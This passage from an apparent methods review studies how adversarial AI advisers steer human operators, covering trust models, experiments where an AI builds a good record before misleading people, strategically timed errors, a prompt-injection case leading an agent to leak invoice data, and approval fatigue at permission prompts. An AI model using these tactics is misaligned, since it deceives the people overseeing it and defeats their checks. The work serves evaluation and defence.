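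The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make, and it is 0 if the operator can't tell correct advice from wrong. The acceptance threshold, c, is 0 halfway between those averages, negative if the operator accepts advice readily, and positive if they are reluctant. The formulas assume that impressions of correct and wrong advice follow normal curves with the same spread.

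In the following invented example, operators see the same advice, some correct and some wrong, under neutral and adversarial presentation. The last two rows show what would have happened if only one of the two measures had changed.

| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral presentation | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Adversarial presentation | 88% | 62% | 0.87 | −0.74 |
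| If only the threshold had changed | 94% | 48% | 1.56 | −0.74 |
| If only discrimination had changed | 76% | 43% | 0.87 | −0.26 |

The adversarial presentation has made operators worse at telling good advice from bad and more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends. These two problems need different remedies. A stern warning might bring the threshold back to −0.26, as in the last row of the table. Operators would then accept less wrong advice than under the adversarial presentation, but they would also reject nearly a quarter of the correct advice. To regain their ability to tell good advice from bad, they would need better evidence or a fairer account of it.

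Accuracy can hide nearly all of this. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 alerts, and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer. With the neutral presentation, operators decide correctly on

900 × 0.85 + 100 × 0.70 = 835 alerts.

With the adversarial presentation, the figure is

900 × 0.88 + 100 × 0.38 = 830 alerts.

Operators accept 62 wrong recommendations instead of 30, but accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. If the AI were right more than about 91% of the time, the adversarial presentation would raise accuracy. An adversary who needs operators to accept only a few wrong recommendations could therefore do serious damage while the usual performance figures look normal.

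Raw percentages can also make a greater willingness to accept advice look like a large loss of discrimination. In the earlier crossed example, the slanted report raised acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60% but acceptance of correct advice only from 85% to 92%. The slant mostly made analysts more willing to accept advice, moving c from −0.39 to −0.83, while d′ fell only from 1.29 to 1.15.

The same calculation gives a rough summary of Berger and colleagues' data. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. They were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at judging when they should. These figures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they are not comparable with the figures in the invented examples, which count every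 acceptance.

A share of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, an operator who accepts 20 out of 20 correct recommendations scores 20.5/21, or 97.6%. The correction has a large effect when there are few cases. A perfect operator would get a d′ of 3.96 with 20 cases of each kind but only 2.77 with five, so the presentations under comparison should have the same number of cases.

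### Trust in wrong answers

Fan and colleagues measured trust through ratings alone in their experiment on misleading explanations. They recruited 205 participants from a US university and an online labour market, and showed each one 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

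A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the explanations by combining options from four dimensions of framing.

| Dimension | Options | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | What-if comparison, key features, analogy or example, step-by-step argument, stated uncertainty, reframing | Bare rationale |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs | General appeal to what the model has learned |
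| Style | Flattering, empathetic | Neutral |
| Format | Visual emphasis, such as bold text, tables or emoji | Plain text |

The researchers call their main measure the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a framing s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation.

The experiment always paired the adversarial explanation with a wrong answer and the benign one with a right answer. This gap would measure a steering effect on trust if both explanations supported the same wrong answer. Here, a gap of zero means that people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones, which is worrying and does not show that the framing had no effect. Participants who could spot wrong answers would produce a large negative gap.

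The table shows average trust by the reason participants gave. The last row is calculated from the study's counts and averages.

| Reason for the rating | Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of ratings (wrong / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 65.0% / 64.5% |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 19.9% / 24.6% |
| Trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | 14.4% / 10.6% |
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 | 100% / 100% |

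Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where participants based their ratings on the explanation and trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust was 1.29 points lower for wrong answers. The researchers conclude that a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer nearly as much as a correct one, and that people who rely on the explanation can't detect the error.

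This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The p-value of .253 for the 0.06-point difference in the first row does not establish that trust was equal. The 95% interval, from −0.05 to 0.18, is fairly narrow, so a large difference within this group is unlikely. But the researchers did not specify in advance which differences would be too small to matter.

A more serious problem is that participants chose their reason, and therefore their group, after seeing the answer and the explanation, so the choice may depend on whether they spotted the error. Someone who recognises a right answer is likely to give it high trust and credit their own knowledge, which removes a high rating from the first row. Someone who recognises a wrong answer may also credit their own knowledge, which removes a low rating. Both effects bring the two averages in the first row closer together. Across all ratings,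 participants trusted right answers nearly 0.4 points more than wrong ones, so they did notice some of the errors.

Participants also made no decisions, so the study provides no direct evidence about reliance. It defines trust as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but the sample question in its appendix is about trust in the explanation. A person could rate their trust in a well-written explanation a 5 and still choose another answer.

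The small gap also doesn't show that framing kept trust high, because a wrong answer with a plain explanation might also have scored 4.5. The gap depends heavily on the questions. On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right answers at 4.98, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more. In business and management, wrong answers scored 5.07 and right ones 4.56, while in politics and history they scored 3.71 and 5.00. A different mix of questions could have produced almost any average gap between these extremes.

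Fan and colleagues describe people with high initial trust in AI as among the most vulnerable. Participants who somewhat trusted AI at the start rated wrong answers 4.80 and right answers 5.12, while neutral participants rated them 4.33 and 4.67. The more trusting group rated both kinds of answer nearly half a point higher, but the gap between right and wrong answers was about the same in both groups. If ratings translate into decisions, more trusting people have a lower threshold for accepting answers, but there is little sign that they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

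### Comparing framings of the same wrong answer

Comparing different framings of wrong answers gives better evidence about how presentation affects trust. Fan and colleagues ranked combinations of framings by their trust gap. The best and worst combinations for the adversary both used a neutral style and visual emphasis. The best also used step-by-step reasoning, citations and statistics, and had a gap of +0.91. The worst also used an analogy and equations, and had a gap of −3.51.

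The exact ranking is not very reliable. The four dimensions allow 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations, and the study has 5,659 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per combination if they were spread evenly. The standard error of each combination's average would then be nearly 0.3 points, and chance alone would put the best combination about 0.7 points above the overall average. Combinations with equations fill all of the bottom ten and half of the top ten. The researchers used equations only for mathematics and logic questions, so these combinations probably had the fewest ratings and therefore the most extreme averages. One combination also appears twice in the bottom ten with different values, so the ranking contains at least one error.

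The broader patterns are more believable because they draw on many more ratings. Citations and statistics earned more trust than a general appeal to the model's learning in nearly every subject, and a neutral style earned more trust than flattery or empathy in most. This suggests that an adversary would gain more trust by sounding like a careful expert. But an honest adviser would use citations too, and they may raise trust in right answers just as much. In that case, citations might lower the acceptance threshold without affecting discrimination. A crossed design that recorded participants' decisions would test this.

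## How trust changes over repeated encounters

An assistant could be right about forty alerts in a row and then recommend closing the one that matters. A single-trial test gives that wrong recommendation to analysts who have never used the assistant, so it misses any trust they would have developed over the first forty alerts. The test can also overestimate later reliance, because analysts who discover that the assistant is often wrong may rely on it much less after a month than on the first day. Fan and colleagues collected 40 trust ratings per person, but no decisions that could show how reliance changes.

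### A rule for updating trust

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, adapt a simple rule that Guo and Yang published in 2021 for people who work with robots. It treats trust as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, whose average is

trust = (1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f).

Here n_s is the number of times the operator has seen the AI succeed, and n_f is the number of times the operator has seen it fail. The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly the operator reacts to each success and each failure. Before the operator has seen any successes or failures, trust is 0.5.

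Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success (w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, both invented), and the AI gives correct advice for four rounds and wrong advice for two. The table shows trust at the end of each round for three operators who differ only in what they learn about the outcomes.

| Round | Advice | Learns every answer | Learns no answers | Assumes advice was right unless someone complains |
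|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Right | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Right | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Right | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The operator who learns every answer has a trust of 0.83 when the first wrong recommendation arrives, whereas a single-trial test would have measured reliance at 0.50. Two errors then cancel the effect of four successes. The operator who learns no answers stays at 0.50 however accurate the AI is. The last operator's trust keeps rising through both errors, which could easily happen with closed alerts.

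People may also start with trust well above 0.50. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with 8 and the 2 in the denominator with 10 gives a starting level of 0.80. Four successes then raise trust only to 0.86, while four known failures lower it to 0.44.

### With and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliance changes over five conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth).

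The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge its quality by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
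|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: participant usually confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, with 123 and 128 undergraduates respectively, so the two groups may have differed. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test for the adviser, which had to talk people out of correct answers they were confident about. Participants would have switched by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 40% on the uncertain questions in Experiment 1.

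With feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, they persuaded 38% and 48% respectively. This 10-point difference in favour of the wrong adviser was not significant (p = 0.35), but with about 50 people in each group, its 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to +30 points, so the advisers may still have differed in persuasiveness. The evidence that feedback matters is much stronger, because the effect of the adviser's record differed significantly between the groups with and without it (p < 0.001).

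Participants without feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But participants who had resisted false claims did not become more sceptical of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In terms of the updating rule, they did not count the disagreement as a failure.

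Even people who recognised a bad adviser sometimes followed it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on the final question. They also could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). An operator who mistakes sabotage for ordinary error may keep using the system.

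Experiment 3 also included a version in which the adviser stated an answer without any conversation. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but the adviser's record had a similar influence. With feedback, hints from the accurate adviser persuaded 25% of participants and hints from the inaccurate one persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore have been learning whether the adviser's answer was a good clue, rather than building a relationship with the adviser through conversation.

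### How much trust a good record earns

Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they learn of errors, rather than gaining it from successes. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it. After four conversations in which the AI was correct, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase.

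That comparison is biased against finding earned trust, because the AI argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones. A fairer comparison uses first conversations in which the AI's answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. In that comparison, the figure rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). This analysis was exploratory, and another version of it fell short of significance.

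Experiment 3 gives a stronger reason to think that an adviser can exploit a good record. In the last conversation, the adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer. It persuaded 67% of participants who had received feedback confirming its record and 38% of those who had not, a gap of 29 points (rough 95% interval 10 to 48). Some of this gap may have arisen because the feedback also told participants that they had been confidently wrong about two earlier questions, which could have made them more willing to defer to anyone. The gap was much smaller on questions that people were unsure about, where almost everyone gave in anyway (95% in Experiment 1 and 90% in Experiment 2). Earning trust first may therefore matter most with operators who would otherwise resist.

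An AI also seems to gain more from a good record than an ordinary person does. In Experiment 4, whose participants were adults recruited online, some had another participant as their adviser instead of the AI. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

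The human advisers were not experts, however. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. People may have given them less credit for correct answers because they explained them poorly. The result does not show that people would trust an AI more than a competent colleague with the same record.

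An earlier experiment deliberately built up the credibility of a supposed AI system among radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast imaging findings. The system suggested a category for every case. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the ten correct cases as a way to establish the system's credibility.

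| Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release on the study, also reports that readers became faster as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less or getting used to the task.

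All 27 radiologists saw the ten correct cases, so the experiment can't show how much those cases contributed to the later errors. A test of earned trust would first give half of the radiologists a mix of correct and wrong suggestions, then give everyone the same wrong suggestions. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated and that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, so the percentages are also a poor guide to routine screening.

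### Which errors cost the most trust

The updating rule counts all failures equally, but operators are more likely to notice an error on a case they understand. They are also less able to resist a false answer on a case they don't understand. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations of all four experiments, the AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. The study's model estimates this gap at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The people who resisted were mainly those who were both confident and right.

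True answers had a clearer advantage over false ones when the advisers were human. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63% (p = 0.06). The advantage did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers, so it is too early to say that AI reduces it.

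*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how an AI's errors affect people's later trust in it. The study considered an adversary who wants people to stop using a good AI. An intruder might want this if a security team's AI assistant were about to expose the intrusion. The 225 participants identified birds in photographs, answering both before and after they saw the AI's answer. The researchers caused the AI to make five errors in the first 16 tasks. For some participants, the errors fell on random photographs, and for others on photographs that people were likely to feel sure about. The AI was right in all of the last ten tasks.

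In those ten tasks, people who had seen errors on the easier photographs agreed with the AI less often (p = 0.03). Their self-reported trust was also lower, though not significantly (p = 0.07). The timing of the errors explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. It had no significant effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, which is a more direct measure of influence than agreement. Every group saw five errors, so the experiment does not show how much the errors reduced trust overall.

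Together, these results suggest that wrong advice is more dangerous on uncertain cases than on easy ones, because it is more likely to persuade the operator and less likely to damage their trust in later advice. An experimenter who puts all of the AI's errors on obvious cases, where operators catch them and become wary, could badly underestimate what an adversary can do.

### Models of trust as measuring instruments

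Musaffar and colleagues used models of trust to choose when an assistant should mislead a team. They recruited 25 teams of three students to play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points between themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and learned the correct answer at the end of the round. For ten rounds, the AI was 75% accurate. For the other 15, it predicted how the team would divide its points and chose between right and wrong answers to do the most harm.

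One version of the assistant used the beta rule, with separate weights for people and AI, and the other used a small neural network trained on earlier teams' behaviour. Scores fell significantly with the neural network (p < 0.01) but not with the beta rule (p = 0.12), although Musaffar and colleagues describe both as effective. Teams gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its errors accumulated, but by then they had already lost points because of those errors.

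The experiment had no group whose AI stayed honest for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions might explain part of the fall. It also had no group whose AI made as many errors at random times, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the timing. The difference between the two versions was significant (p < 0.05), which is some evidence that an adversary does more harm when it has a better model of trust.

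An experimenter can also use these models for measurement, by fitting one to each group's decisions and comparing the weights. Suppose a slanted explanation makes an error look like bad luck, so that w_f falls from 2 to 0.5. After four successes and one failure, trust would be 0.77 instead of 0.63. The explanation would have steered the operator by changing what they learned from the error, even if it didn't affect their decision in that round.

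This works only if the model predicts behaviour well. Musaffar and colleagues tested their models on teams they had not used to fit them. The neural network predicted the division of points best. The beta rule did worse than assuming that players always divided their points equally, though it was slightly better at predicting the team's total score. The paper that Musaffar and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the psychological model more favourably, as not far behind the neural network. Even so, the beta rule is safer to use for illustrating how trust changes than for measuring a particular operator's trust.

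Lu and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, in which the operator moves between a few unobserved levels of trust. The chance of moving depends on the current level, whether the AI has made an error and how confident the operator is about the case. They report 87% accuracy for a separate model that predicts whether people will be confident about a photograph, but that figure doesn't measure how well they can predict trust. They tested their method for timing errors only on simulated people, and in the main test the same kind of model generated those people's behaviour.

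Any accuracy figure needs a simple baseline for comparison. If operators accept 80% of the advice they receive, a model that always predicts acceptance will be right 80% of the time without using any information about trust.

Training an adversary on a model of human choice goes back to *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). They fitted neural networks to people's choices in simple games, trained adversaries against those networks, and then used the adversaries to steer real people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used much smaller networks to examine how such steering works in two simple tasks, one in which people repeatedly chose between two options and another in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others.

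George and colleagues looked for fixed points, the levels at which a person's tendency to choose an option settles if the same outcome keeps recurring. When people chose between two options, the adversary raised the fixed point for unrewarded choices from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, or from about 44% to 75% in probability. The researchers conclude that the adversary changed people's habits of choice over time, not just their choices on individual trials. A person's fixed point before the manipulation also predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation.

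They propose fitting such models to records of people's behaviour and looking for unusual shifts. In a security centre, this could help an auditor notice that analysts had begun to accept one kind of recommendation much more readily. But a change in the alerts themselves could also cause such a shift. The adversaries in these tasks controlled rewards, not explanations or evidence, so it is still unknown whether the method would detect a slanted presentation.

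### Choosing the rounds, the feedback and the washout

Jones and colleagues established a record with four conversations, and Dratsch and colleagues with ten correct cases. The beta rule suggests that the length of the record mostly affects how trust changes after an error. With the same weights as before, one known error would have the following effect.

| Correct rounds before the error | Trust before | Trust after |
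|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Trust is only 12 points higher after 20 correct rounds than after 4, but an error then lowers it by about 8 points instead of 21. An adversary with a long record could therefore make several errors before operators stopped listening, and a five-round test would miss this. But the rule assumes that operators remember every round. If they remember only the last five, trust falls from 0.86 to 0.63 after one error, however long the earlier record was. An experimenter can test which assumption is closer to the truth by randomly assigning operators to short or long records and comparing how much trust each group loses after an error.

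Such a test also needs many operators, because each person often makes the critical decision only once. With 50 operators in each of two groups, and half of them accepting the advice, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Halving that margin requires about 190 operators per group.

The adversary may also change during a long test. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 had to argue for a false answer, it gave up its position in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. A rise like this would make operators look more resistant in later rounds than they were. The experimenter should check the transcripts for abandoned positions and report how often they occur in each round.

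Feedback in a test should resemble what operators get at work. Jones and colleagues compared immediate, authoritative feedback with none, but most workplaces provide something in between. In alert triage, feedback also depends on the decision. If the assistant wrongly recommends closing an alert, an analyst who escalates it anyway may hear a colleague confirm the attack, while one who closes it may never hear about the case again. Analysts misled by the assistant are therefore the least likely to find out, and a test that tells everyone the answer would hide this problem. A better test would include one group with full feedback, one with none and one that learns only what its own decisions would have revealed.

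If the same operators use both a neutral and an adversarial assistant, the experimenter needs a washout, a period between the two in which the effects of the first can fade. Lu and colleagues found that the timing of earlier errors still affected agreement with the AI over the next ten tasks, so a short run of correct advice may not be enough. Under the beta rule, an operator whose trust has fallen from 0.83 to 0.50 after two errors needs 20 correct rounds to return to 0.83. Even then, the washout would not restore the original state, because the operator would have a much longer record and react less to the next error.

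A break of days or weeks might work better, but these experiments don't establish how long it should be. Taib and colleagues left six weeks between readings of the same mammograms, which may help radiologists forget the images without resetting their trust in the AI. Renaming the assistant may not reset trust either, because people bring expectations from other AI systems. It is usually safer to assign each operator to only one assistant and recruit more operators. If that is too expensive, the experimenter can vary which assistant comes first and measure reliance again before introducing the second, using an equivalence test to check that reliance has returned to its starting level.

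## What a test shows when the human can only approve or reject

At a passive checkpoint, the assistant might ask "Close this alert as harmless?" and offer one button to approve and one to reject. If the analyst approves, the test records the approval and usually how long the decision took, but not the reason for it. The analyst may have agreed that the alert was harmless, read the request and trusted the assistant, or clicked without reading. They may also have not understood the request, or suspected a problem but had no way to look into it.

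An adversary would exploit these reasons in different ways, so an experimenter has to add something to the click to tell them apart.

| Why the operator approved | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Did not read the request | Ask straight afterwards what the request was |
| Trusted the AI | Tell a random half of the operators about errors in the AI's record, and compare approvals |
| Did not understand the request | Ask what the action would do |
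| Had no means to check | Give a random half of the operators the evidence |
| Wanted the action to go ahead | Ask, or compare the action with the operator's own instructions |

### Prompts that leave out the evidence

Approval prompts have become common with AI agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages on a person's behalf. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

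*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the missing information matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

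Eighty volunteers judged requests like this, 20 with each of four displays. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c), defined as before and calculated from the pooled approval rates.

| Display | Approved unsafe requests | Approved harmless requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
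| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People with the full log approved unsafe requests at a rate 22.5 percentage points lower than people with the short description. A rough 95% interval for this reduction is 5 to 40 points, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person. The benefit of organising the same facts differently is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They describe their analyses as exploratory.

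The median decision with the short description took 16 seconds, long enough to read a short prompt. Many participants probably read it and could not have known that anything was wrong. An experimenter who tested only that display might have blamed the 55% on carelessness.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked developers for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warns that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users approved 93% of prompts at the time of that March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

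A high approval rate does not by itself show fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests. A long run of approvals also does not show what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue may explain them.

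Approving without much thought is also common among people who are careful in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%). The survey data are self-reported and can't show what caused this last difference.

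*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the approver's role is itself partly to blame for poor oversight. To judge each request properly, an approver has to know the task well, follow the agent's plan, remember its earlier actions and foresee side effects, and current displays give little help with any of this. The paper also argues that people lose these skills as they hand more work to AI. It is a position paper based on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but it suggests that telling operators to pay attention will not be enough.

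### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's August post reports a direct test of attention. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

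Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that the classifier had allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both.

Anthropic used these figures to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The post doesn't give the wording of the dangerous commands or say how often testers rejected harmless ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests make people careless, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt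 injection. In its March post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

The setting may also have affected the result. The testers worked in an environment built only for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. This would make them less careful than developers working on their own projects. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

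For research on manipulation, the more important limitation is that nobody wrote the prompt to persuade. The testers saw a plainly dangerous command with no misleading explanation, and no group saw the same command presented differently. The 13.6% is therefore a baseline for vigilance, the rate at which people catch an obvious danger among routine requests, rather than a measure of steering.

The experiment suggests that an adversary who controls the agent could steer operators without rewording the dangerous request, by sending dozens of harmless ones first. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a natural explanation, although the post does not say how the researchers decided when the dangerous command would appear. If quick, careless testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for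 some of the fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An experimenter could measure the effect by randomising how many harmless requests come before the dangerous one.

### The floor effect

If operators catch 13.6% of dangerous requests under a neutral presentation, an adversarial presentation can lower that rate by at most 13.6 points. After fifty prompts, when operators catch only 5%, it can lower the rate by at most 5 points. Because of this floor effect, a small measured difference may mean either that operators resisted the manipulation or that they were already approving almost everything.

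In the table, an adversarial presentation is assumed to lower the acceptance threshold by half a standard deviation in each setting. The rejection rates under a neutral presentation come from real experiments. The last column gives the number of operators needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the resulting fall in the rejection rate at the 5% level, if each operator sees one dangerous request.

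| Dangerous requests rejected, neutral | Rejected, adversarial | Fall | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% (Yan's experiment, described below) | 39.9% | 19.7 points | About 100 |
| 45.0% (Hossain and colleagues, short description) | 26.6% | 18.4 points | About 100 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 5.5% | 8.1 points | About 200 |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 1.6% | 3.4 points | About 430 |

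The same influence on the operator lowers the rejection rate by nearly 20 points in one setting and just over 3 in another. An equivalence test with a 5-point limit would not correct for this. With enough operators, a passive checkpoint where they reject only 5% of dangerous requests at baseline would pass the test however strong the manipulation was. A small effect also doesn't show that the checkpoint is secure, because about 95% of dangerous requests would get through without any manipulation.

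The floor depends on the test as well as on the role. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. (Other groups used automated review or permission policies written in advance.) Seven of the actions went beyond the tasks participants had given the assistant. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required. The prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers did.

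Rejection rates also varied between actions. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Some who allowed the call may have been glad of it, but the click can't show that either. To avoid a floor effect, an experimenter can first test a range of cases with a neutral presentation, then keep those that operators reject perhaps 50% to 80% of the time. The results will apply to cases of that difficulty. The experimenter should report the neutral rejection rate next to every steering effect.

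### What can lie behind an acceptance

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did before they accepted an AI agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they kept prompting the AI and approving its actions while thinking little about the content, and some realised this only when something went wrong.

In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read, test and edit the code and question the agent, so they could do far more than someone who can only approve or reject. They also knew that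 the checks covered only basic functions.

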